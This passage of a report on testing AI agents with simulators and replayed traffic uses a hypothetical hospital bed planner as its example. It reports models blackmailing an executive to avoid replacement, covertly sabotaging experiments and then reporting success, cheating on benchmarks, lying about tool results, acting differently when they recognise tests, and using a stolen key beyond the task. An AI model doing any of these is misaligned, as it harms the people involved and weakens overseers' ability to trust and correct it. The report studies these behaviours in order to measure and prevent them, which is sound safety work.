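|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, simulator with the highest success rate | 22.2% | 36.4% | 1.6 |
| Seshadri and colleagues, American participants | 50% | 54.8% | 1.1 |
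| Bean and colleagues, naming a condition | 39.3% | over 65.5% | over 1.7 |
| Bean and colleagues, level of care | 42.7% | over 55.8% | over 1.3 |

Even within Bean and colleagues' study, the factor depends on which answer counts as the failure. As with the robots, the factors come from common failures and can't be used to predict rare ones.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running every task with simulators and then a smaller, varied set with people. The hospital group could test its bed planner this way. For example, the planner might handle 90% of 1,000 simulated requests correctly. Real coordinators would then make 100 of the same requests. If the planner scored 91% on those 100 with simulated coordinators but 82% with real ones, subtracting the nine-point difference from 90% would give a corrected estimate of 81%.

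The correction removes the simulator's bias, but the extra simulated runs may add no precision. Let *R* and *S* be 1 if the planner succeeds on a request with the real and the simulated coordinator, and 0 if it fails. Then

Var(*R* − *S*) = Var(*R*) + Var(*S*) − 2 Cov(*R*, *S*)

The corrected estimate is more precise than the 100 real results alone only if the covariance is more than about half of Var(*S*), which means the planner has to fail on largely the same requests with both kinds of coordinator. If it succeeded with both on 78 of the 100 requests, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 3.8 for the real results alone. With slopes near zero, like those for naming conditions in Bean and colleagues' study, the simulated runs would only add noise.

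### Simulators based on real users

Several teams have improved simulated users by starting from records of real ones. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine models on mathematics problems or documents and then rated the model. When simulated users were given an ordinary prompt, the rank correlation between ratings based on their conversations and the human ratings was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when each simulated user had a profile of a real person, including their knowledge, message length and way of giving feedback. Evaluation with these simulators cost less than 3% as much as evaluation by people.

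However, the profiles came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulators were meant to reproduce. A developer testing a new planner has no such conversations and would have to use profiles from an older system, which might not apply. *RealUserSim* (2026) took 7,275 profiles from conversations between people and chatbots, with controls against this kind of leakage. Using them raised the rate at which simulated behaviour matched real behaviour from 24.2% to 45.3%. It also lowered agents' success on τ-bench by a little over 3% on average. This drop is consistent with the direction of Zhou and colleagues' results, but it is much smaller than the 14-point gap they found for the most generous simulator.

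Training the simulator may work better than prompting it. *AutoSim* (2026) simulates people who use a conversational search system. To measure realism, the researchers trained a classifier to tell real sessions from simulated ones and calculated its AUC, the chance that it correctly picks the real session from a random pair of one real and one simulated session, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. No prompt brought the AUC below 0.85, but fine-tuning the simulator's weights brought it to 0.45. Realism also affected the evaluation. On turns where real users found nothing relevant, a prompted simulator got a relevant passage 57% of the time. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports that, at every model size, trained simulators gave ratings closer to the human ratings in SimulatorArena than prompted ones did.

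Training a model to imitate people does not always make it a good simulator, however. Zhou and colleagues included four models that other teams had fine-tuned for this purpose, and the best of them scored 67.2 on the index, below most of the ordinary models in their main comparison. One introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results to difficulty following complex role-playing instructions. *AutoSim*'s simulator, by contrast, was trained on the same kind of task used to evaluate it.

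Developers also need to tell good simulators from bad ones, and the usual measures miss serious faults. Hengguang Zhou, I-Hung Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in a simulated user who works with an agent on software, designs and other products. The faults included approving broken work and pursuing a different goal from the real person's. Measures adapted from three earlier studies each detected five or six of the faults, and those adapted from the 451-person study detected none. Measures that compare average behaviour can easily miss a user who wants the wrong thing but asks for it in a normal way. None of the adapted measures detected that the simulated user favoured one agent over the others, although this changed the agents' ranking.

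The researchers' own measures caught all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the measures were designed in response to these gaps. Their comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions is more useful. The simulator from SimulatorArena best reproduced the ranking of agents. As with GPT-4o on τ-bench, the simulator that behaved most like the users was not the best predictor.

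### Simulated merchants and real sales

A simulation can also be useful without predicting what any individual will do. *MAS4BE* (Wang, Zhao and Ma, 2027), a conference paper released in November 2026, describes a system that Alibaba uses to decide which merchants its sales staff should contact. It simulates about 20,000 merchants and 30 sales representatives, one day at a time. A language model generates each merchant's response to a sales contact, and ordinary code limits how far that response can change the merchant's interest in buying. Over 28 days, the simulated average interest correlated with the real daily purchase rate at 0.80 to 0.89 for four products.

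In a field experiment, the researchers then randomly divided 29,526 merchants among three methods of ranking them for contact. Representatives could still decide whom to call.

| Ranking method | Made a first purchase within 28 days |
|---|---|
| Existing score | 1.85% |
| Existing score and time since last contact | 1.89% |
| The same, with signals from the simulation | 2.43% |

The simulation's signals raised the purchase rate by 0.54 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.01. With 9,842 merchants in each group, that is about 53 extra purchases. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, and Wang, Zhao and Ma call the result borderline and note that it comes from one platform in one region. Even so, evidence from a randomised experiment on real merchants is rare.

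The company may not have needed simulated merchants to get the benefit. In an offline test, the researchers gave a purchase-prediction model either the simulation's signals or each industry's actual purchase rate over the previous 28 days. The simulation's signals produced 88% of the improvement that the actual rates did. A simple average from the sales records might therefore have worked as well in the field, but the experiment did not test one.

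The experiment also did not test the simulation's planning forecasts. Planners can use the simulation to estimate the effect of having each representative make more calls. For one product, it predicted 14.7% more sales when the daily limit rose from three calls to ten, and no further gain at twenty. Nobody has tried these limits on real merchants. The simulation also overestimated the absolute number of sales for that product. It produced about 29 a day before counting any that resulted from calls, while the real total was about 24.

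### War and crisis games

Alibaba could try a different limit and count the sales, but no one can find out what would really have happened in a war or crisis game, where players act as leaders and commanders in an invented conflict. Real crises between major powers are few and unlike one another, and each shows only the results of the choices leaders made, not of those they rejected. A language model can play one of the sides or advise a human player, but there is no database, diagnosis or purchase to check its choices against.

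Researchers can instead compare the model with human experts, but a war game has no record of real outcomes to check the experts' opinions against. Breda and colleagues' study of symptoms had a record to check against. Clinicians ranked three lists of possible diagnoses for each of 517 people, without knowing that one list came from a chatbot and two from other clinicians. They put the chatbot's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. By itself, this shows only that the clinicians found the chatbot's lists convincing. The researchers then checked the lists against the diagnosis that each person reported receiving from a healthcare provider, and the chatbot's lists were more accurate than the clinicians'.

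Expert judgement is also less reliable in a war game. Bean and colleagues took their correct answers from doctors too, but doctors regularly learn what happened to patients with a sudden severe headache. Nobody has that kind of experience with nuclear crises. The experts in a game are role-playing, as the 451 customers were, and may act differently when the danger is real. A model's agreement with them is not independent confirmation either, because the model has probably learned from the same histories and strategic writing as the experts.

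Close agreement with experts can therefore support the claim that a model could replace a human player in that game without greatly changing how it goes. The model has to match the range of expert choices as well as the most common one. If nine in ten experts hold back and one attacks, a model that always holds back agrees with 90% of them, but a game played only by such models would never include the attack, which may be the event the organisers most wanted to study.

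Testers can detect some faults without knowing the right answer. If a model's decision changes when the same options appear in a different order, as happened in Boresta and colleagues' simulated emergency department, its advice depends on something other than the crisis. Testers can also change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the other side has already begun to withdraw, and see whether the decision changes. A model that fails either test is unfit to advise in a crisis, but one that passes both could still recommend a disastrous action.

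## Planners that recognise or exploit a test

A planner can make a test result misleading even when the sandbox is accurate. It may behave differently because it judges that it is being tested, or it may score well without doing the task. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's correct recognition that it is being tested.

Both problems could arise in the hospital group's sandbox. If every simulated patient has a name like "Test Patient 14", a planner might check isolation requirements more carefully than it would on the wards. If the score counts patients placed in clean beds by the deadline, a planner that can edit the bed list could mark a dirty bed as clean, and the validator would accept the plan.

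### The blackmail experiment

In 2025, Anthropic had 16 models handle a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail the executive in 86 of 100 runs. The rate was 96% when its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's plans.

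The researchers then added a notice to the instructions. It told the model that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and that it should consider which before going on. They ran this version 500 times and sorted the runs by the model's written conclusion. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Claude Opus 4's conclusion | Runs | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
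| This is a test | 324 (64.8%) | 21 (6.5%) |
| This is real | 107 (21.4%) | 59 (55.1%) |
| No view | 69 (13.8%) | – |

Across the runs in which the model concluded that the scenario was either real or a test, it blackmailed 19% of the time. If that conclusion caused the difference in blackmail rates between the two groups, the test badly understates the danger. A model that recognised every real case as real would blackmail 55% of the time, a transfer factor of about 3.

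But the comparison does not establish cause, because nobody assigned the runs to the two groups. The model's reasoning determined the group, and the same reasoning led to the decision about blackmail. Suppose, with invented figures, that some runs reason carefully and others hastily. Careful runs usually notice that the story is implausible, and they also rarely choose blackmail:

| | Concluded "test" | Blackmailed | Concluded "real" | Blackmailed |
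|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 careful runs | 760 | 38 (5%) | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| 200 hasty runs | 40 | 28 (70%) | 160 | 112 (70%) |
| All 1,000 runs | 800 | 66 (8%) | 200 | 114 (57%) |

The totals in this example are similar to Anthropic's, even though the conclusion has no effect on blackmail. The influence could also be reversed, if reasoning already heading towards blackmail tends to describe the situation as real. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

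The notice provides better evidence, because the researchers decided which runs included it. Even if all 69 undecided runs ended in blackmail, the rate with the notice was at most 30%, far below the 86% or 96% without it. If the rest of the prompt was the same, asking the model to consider whether it was in a test reduced blackmail. The reason is less clear, since the notice also made the model deliberate for longer and hinted that somebody might be watching.

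The follow-up study *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in simulated workplaces. Models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information. In the code scenario, the model worked as a research agent on an experiment it had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, it made the procedure do nothing and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200.

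Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote this (58%) and 4 of the 8 where it did not (50%). The margin of error on that difference is more than 40 points, so the true effect could be large in either direction.

Lynch and colleagues also note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Those scenarios have been public since 2025, so a newer model could do well on them partly because it recognises them.

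### Telling the model what the test is for

A more direct experiment changes what the model is told about the test but keeps the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a planted opportunity to cheat and, in some runs, added a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it avoids the sorting problem in the blackmail comparison.

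Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that merely stating that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, while stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the line in that experiment revealed part of the objective by saying that the benchmark measured behaviour rather than ability. The results may also differ because the experiments used different models.

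Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in production. The tests involved long tasks in which the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's objective. A model that mistakes a test of restraint for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol completely misjudged the purpose of one test in about 70% of samples, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model.

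Evaluation awareness can therefore raise or lower the transfer factor. The factor could be about 3, if the blackmail comparison reflects a real effect, or below 1, as in Hsu and Arnesen's tests. The hospital group could not correct for evaluation awareness by adding a standard safety margin.

Conversely, a deployed model can mistake a real situation for a simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute that simulated difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes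 that the environment is simulated, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of danger.

AISI points to earlier security incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then went beyond their permitted scope. Many real hospital records also look artificial. For example, emergency departments often register unidentified patients under placeholder names, and a bed planner that mistook "Unknown Male 3" for a test case might take less care with a real person.

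### Why a fall in stated awareness is ambiguous

Testers usually look for evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning. As Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic said that this did not undermine its safety assessment, but called it an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. OpenAI's system cards give later figures from Apollo and AISI:

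| Model | Tester and conditions | Samples with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Apollo, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, two tests of sabotage | 3.2% and 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo, compared with GPT-6 Astra at very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

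These rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5's rate is 43% in one comparison and 27.7% in another, and GPT-5.6 Sol's ranges from 3.2% to 16%. Comparing models is useful only when their rates come from the same comparison.

Even then, the fall from 43% to 16% has two possible explanations. Ignoring false alarms,

stated awareness = share of tests recognised × share of recognitions put into words

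Apollo's data cannot show whether the newer model recognised fewer tests or只 mentioned recognising them less often. If both models put 86% of their recognitions into words, the share of tests recognised fell from 50% to about 19%, and the newer model's results are more trustworthy. But if both models recognised 80% of the tests, the share of those recognitions put into words fell from 54% to 20%. The newer model's results are then no more trustworthy than the older model's, and testers who rely on what the model writes will miss more of the tests it recognises.

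In a March 2026 study of how its o3 model developed, OpenAI looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or monitoring that happens outside the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming became more common during training to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. This is unsurprising, since working out what the grader rewards helps a model earn reward. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests.

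Later training had mixed effects. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and bad behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and bad behaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

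Researchers can also examine a model's internal signals, which might reveal awareness of a test that its output does not mention, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos 5.2. A second model classified 43% of audit transcripts as showing a substantive choice shaped by awareness of being tested, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the system card and objects that the card gives almost no information about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers have reason to doubt the audit's results but cannot correct them.

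Similarly, Apollo did not consider GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model recognised the tests so often and the testing period was short. One response is to make tests harder to tell apart from real use. When OpenAI replayed real traffic to GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it found very little metagaming.

### When the score stops measuring the task

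A model can also exploit a test that it has recognised. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified a web-research benchmark and obtained its protected answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence of the model's research skills. But a model can exploit a test without recognising it. The coding agent in Stoica's example made a database faster by no longer storing data, which would pass a test that measured only speed, whether or not the agent knew it was being tested.

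Exploitation can make a score almost meaningless. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

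| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The confidence intervals cover chance variation within each method, but the estimate varies more than twentyfold depending on the method used.

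Suppose the bed planner solves 60 of 100 simulated cases properly, fails 20 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 75% if the group discards those cases. The 60% is the right figure for a hospital that wants to know how often it will get a usable plan, because a plan that marks a dirty bed as clean is unusable, but it may understate what the planner could do if it were unable to cheat. The 75% assumes the planner would have done as well on the discarded cases as on the others, which is too generous if it cheats mostly on hard cases. METR's estimate moved so much further because discarding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

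All three figures also depend on detecting the cheating. When peralice reviewed runs that an automated grader had flagged, the flags first looked like false alarms. But the numbers in Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions differed from those in its code. A hospital manager who read only the planner's account of its work would miss this kind of discrepancy.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this, the monitoring would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives a less reassuring interpretation, because the same model so rarely stated its awareness of tests. Catching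 clumsy cheating is weak evidence that monitors would catch skilful concealment, which may be harder to detect.

### What contrived scenarios can show

Critics of the blackmail experiment object that nothing like its scenario will occur in real use. Anthropic's researchers designed the scenario to leave the model no good alternative to blackmail. The emails implied that honest persuasion had failed and that the chief executive and the board were out of reach. The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic describes a related scenario, in which the model could let an executive die, as "extremely contrived".

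A rate from such a scenario is not a forecast. The rate of harm in deployment is

Σ P(*s*) × P(harm | *s*)

where the sum runs over every situation *s* that the planner may meet. The experiment estimated P(harm | *s*) for a few situations and P(*s*) for none. If a situation like the one in the emails arose once in ten million tasks, a blackmail rate of 96% would add about one case in ten million to the total. It would also say nothing about the other terms in the sum. And a model trained on a great deal of fiction may have treated the affair, the deadline and the threat as the start of a familiar plot.

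Anthropic replies that it was looking for possible failures, to warn of them before they appear in real use. It considers the exact scenarios unlikely but similar ones possible, and more likely as companies deploy more agents. Lynch and colleagues likewise say that they deliberately searched for interesting failures, so their frequencies are rough and cannot be used to rank the models. This is a good defence of the experiments, because a single failure is enough to refute the claim that a model's safety training rules out blackmail. It does not justify quoting the 96% as the risk in real use.

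A failure in a test matters for deployment only if a similar situation can arise there and the model would behave the same way in it. Lynch and colleagues ask whether their own cases meet both conditions. Their blackmail scenario gives little reason to think a similar situation would arise in deployment. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, so it is unclear whether they would behave the same way outside the test.

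Behaviour outside tests gives the reply some support. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no real case of a model turning against its operator in this way. A year later, Lynch and colleagues cited an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. Coercion and concealment do occur in real use, but this evidence does not confirm the experiment's blackmail rate.

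Comparisons within a contrived scenario can also be useful, because the researchers control what changes. Explicit instructions not to exploit personal affairs or disclose confidential information reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail from 96% to 37% of runs, and its leaking of documents from 96% to 75%. The reductions might be larger or smaller elsewhere, but both behaviours continued despite the instructions, which is a reason not to rely on a written prohibition where software could block the action.

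The hospital group could build such a scenario for its own planner, with one isolation room and a deadline that the planner can meet only by falsifying the cleaning record. If the planner falsified the record even once, the group could remove its permission to edit cleaning records without first estimating how often the situation arises on real wards. If the planner behaved well in every run, the group should still consider removing the permission, because the planner may have recognised the test.

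## Forecasting deployment by replaying real traffic

A contrived scenario can show that a planner is capable of falsifying a cleaning record, but not how often it will encounter situations that could lead it to do so. A developer whose earlier model is already in use has a record of which situations arise and how often. In a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI takes real conversations with the earlier model, has the unreleased model answer instead, and counts the bad answers.

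### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
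4. Grade every reply for each listed behaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies that show the behaviour is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and 9 kinds of misconduct, such as lying about a tool's results. GPT-5 scored both the forecast and the outcome, so a fault in its grading could affect both equally and go unnoticed.

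The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main results are therefore about a chatbot, and their relevance to planners depends on a smaller experiment with tools.

The GPT-5.4 forecast is the best test of the method because the researchers committed to it before they saw the outcome. They registered one version before the release in March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered another on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the production results. They reconstructed the forecasts for earlier releases retrospectively.

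### How accurate the forecasts were

These are five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, with the transfer factor for each.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Transfer factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| Presenting uncertain claims as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |
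| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common.

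Forecasts of direction were more accurate than forecasts of rates. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's existing safety test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the replay predicted the direction of 84% of such changes correctly. However, three of the existing test's six misses were in one category, extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test could only predict no change. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the existing test in 7, a difference that could easily be chance.

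OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 forecasts. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they sound. Some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so any method that knows roughly which ones are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

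The researchers had predicted that the replay would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, but their statistical test did not support this. Although the replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, its average score was slightly worse. Calculator hacking accounts for most of that difference, though the replay would still have had no advantage if that behaviour were excluded.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But assuming no change is bound to do badly in those categories. A developer cannot know in advance which they will be, only where the replay forecasts a large change. It did so in six categories, where its forecast was at most about half GPT-5.2's real rate or at least about double it. The forecast was closer to the truth than the old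 rate in three of them and further away in three.

The forecasts of direction may have done better because they compare the new model's replay with the old model's, so a flaw that affects both equally cancels out.

None of the forecast rates for GPT-5.4 was too high by a factor of more than 1.5, but nine were too low by more than that. A cautious developer could have multiplied every forecast by four. This would have raised the forecasts for 19 of the 20 behaviours to at least their real rates, but the forecast for calculator hacking would still have been a fifth of the real rate.

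### Changed requests or an unfaithful replay

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different requests, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, the researchers ran another replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. Let *F* be the original forecast, *M* the rate in this later replay and *A* the actual rate. Then

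*A* / *F* = (*M* / *F*) × (*A* / *M*)

*M* / *F* measures the effect of changed requests, since only the conversations differ. *A* / *M* measures the effect of an unfaithful environment, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same. These effects can offset each other. If changed requests double a behaviour and the replay overstates it twofold, the forecast will be right by luck.

With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replies were generated by software that worked differently from the software used in production. They have since corrected this fault but have not yet published a comparable forecast to show how much the correction helped.

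The hospital group could measure *A* / *M* before it releases anything by replaying last month's requests to the planner already in use and checking whether that planner fails as often in the replay as it did on the wards. If the planner sent 20 patients to unsuitable beds on the wards but only two in the replay, the group should not trust the replay's forecast for the next version.

In another experiment, forecasts got surprisingly little worse when they were based on old requests. These were 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This matters because outside evaluators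 generally cannot get real conversations from the companies, as OpenAI acknowledges. But the result may not carry over to hospitals, because WildChat's users were talking to earlier versions of the same product. There is no public collection of hospital bed requests, and one hospital's requests may not resemble another's.

Recent data is still preferable, because the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within a release than it changed from one release to the next. Some of that weekly variation came from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions while it was in use.

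### Whether the model can tell

Because evaluation awareness can distort a forecast, Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all with GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real conversations | Ordinary test runs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the run as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |

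The ordinary tests, both public and private, included coding tasks, mathematics problems and tests of deception. The copy of the model mostly recognised them by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

On all three measures, the replay was within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations. OpenAI reports that the copy classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests. That is much better than realistic-looking invented scenarios have done, because everything in a replay up to the last reply is real. A planner's replay has an additional weakness, since the tools' responses after that point may be artificial.

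### When the planner uses tools

A chatbot needs only the conversation so far to write its next reply, but a planner may call hundreds of tools before it finishes, and each tool's response depends on records that have changed since the original run. The developer also cannot run an unreleased planner on the live systems, because it might delete the data or leak the passwords that the test is meant to protect.

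Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's employees had worked with GPT-5.4, all from a subset for which they could recover the complete code. GPT-5.5 took over the last turn of each session, and GPT-5.4 played the tools with the help of:

- the original session, so that the same command could get the same response, including any temporary fault
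- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then received the real and simulated endings in random order and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected by chance. In another check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions and misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions.

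The 49.5% result shows only that one model could not tell the endings apart, not that the tools would have responded that way. The original session also helps least when the new planner takes a different route from the old one, which is when a developer most needs to know what would have happened.

OpenAI has since used the method on a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. For Astra's system card, it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, a reduction of 53%. Because these counts are small, sampling error alone means the true reduction could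 plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. The card gives no corresponding rate for Astra's real use, so readers cannot check the forecast.

This replay was also easier to recognise. The judge chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI considers the judge's result more informative, because several different models produced the original sessions. Part of the difference does come from Astra itself, since Sol's rate on the same tasks was only 2.8%. But the 9.6% describes the model whose behaviour OpenAI wanted to forecast, not a judge. After OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

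### How well language models imitate tools

Independent evidence suggests that a convincing response can hide a wrong result. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received the current records of a small simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the records. The researchers then ran the code to get the right answer.

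The models predicted the records correctly 99% to 100% of the time when the call should have changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it should have changed something. Turning on the models' reasoning mode raised the latter range to 19% to 25%. In a larger set of examples, accuracy fell as the number of changes rose. It was 53% to 81% for one change, 11% to 19% for four, and 1% to 6% for five.

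Some of these errors were unavoidable. Many tools record the time of a change, which a model cannot predict without running the code, and one wrong value makes the whole answer count as wrong. Other errors were avoidable. When one tool call marked a task as completed, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already completed, although the records in the prompt listed it as "in progress". On another call, four models rejected valid wildlife sightings for breaking rules that were not in the code, such as a limit on latitude.

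For four of the models, at least half of the wrong predictions with three or more changes still included exactly the right reply. The planner would have read that its action had worked, even though the simulated records no longer matched those the real tool would have produced. A judge who read only the transcript would also have missed the error, which is a reason to be wary of the 49.5%.

OpenAI's simulator is less exposed to this problem because it can run commands in a copy of the code. The risk is greatest for systems the simulator cannot copy. In the hospital group, moving Ana from room 9 to bed 22 changes her location, the status of both beds and the time of her last move, so a language model simulating the move would have to get all four changes right. The group would do better to copy the bed database and run the real transfer function on the copy. It could use a language model to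 simulate responses that no code produces, such as a ward's written answer to a question.

### What a replay leaves out

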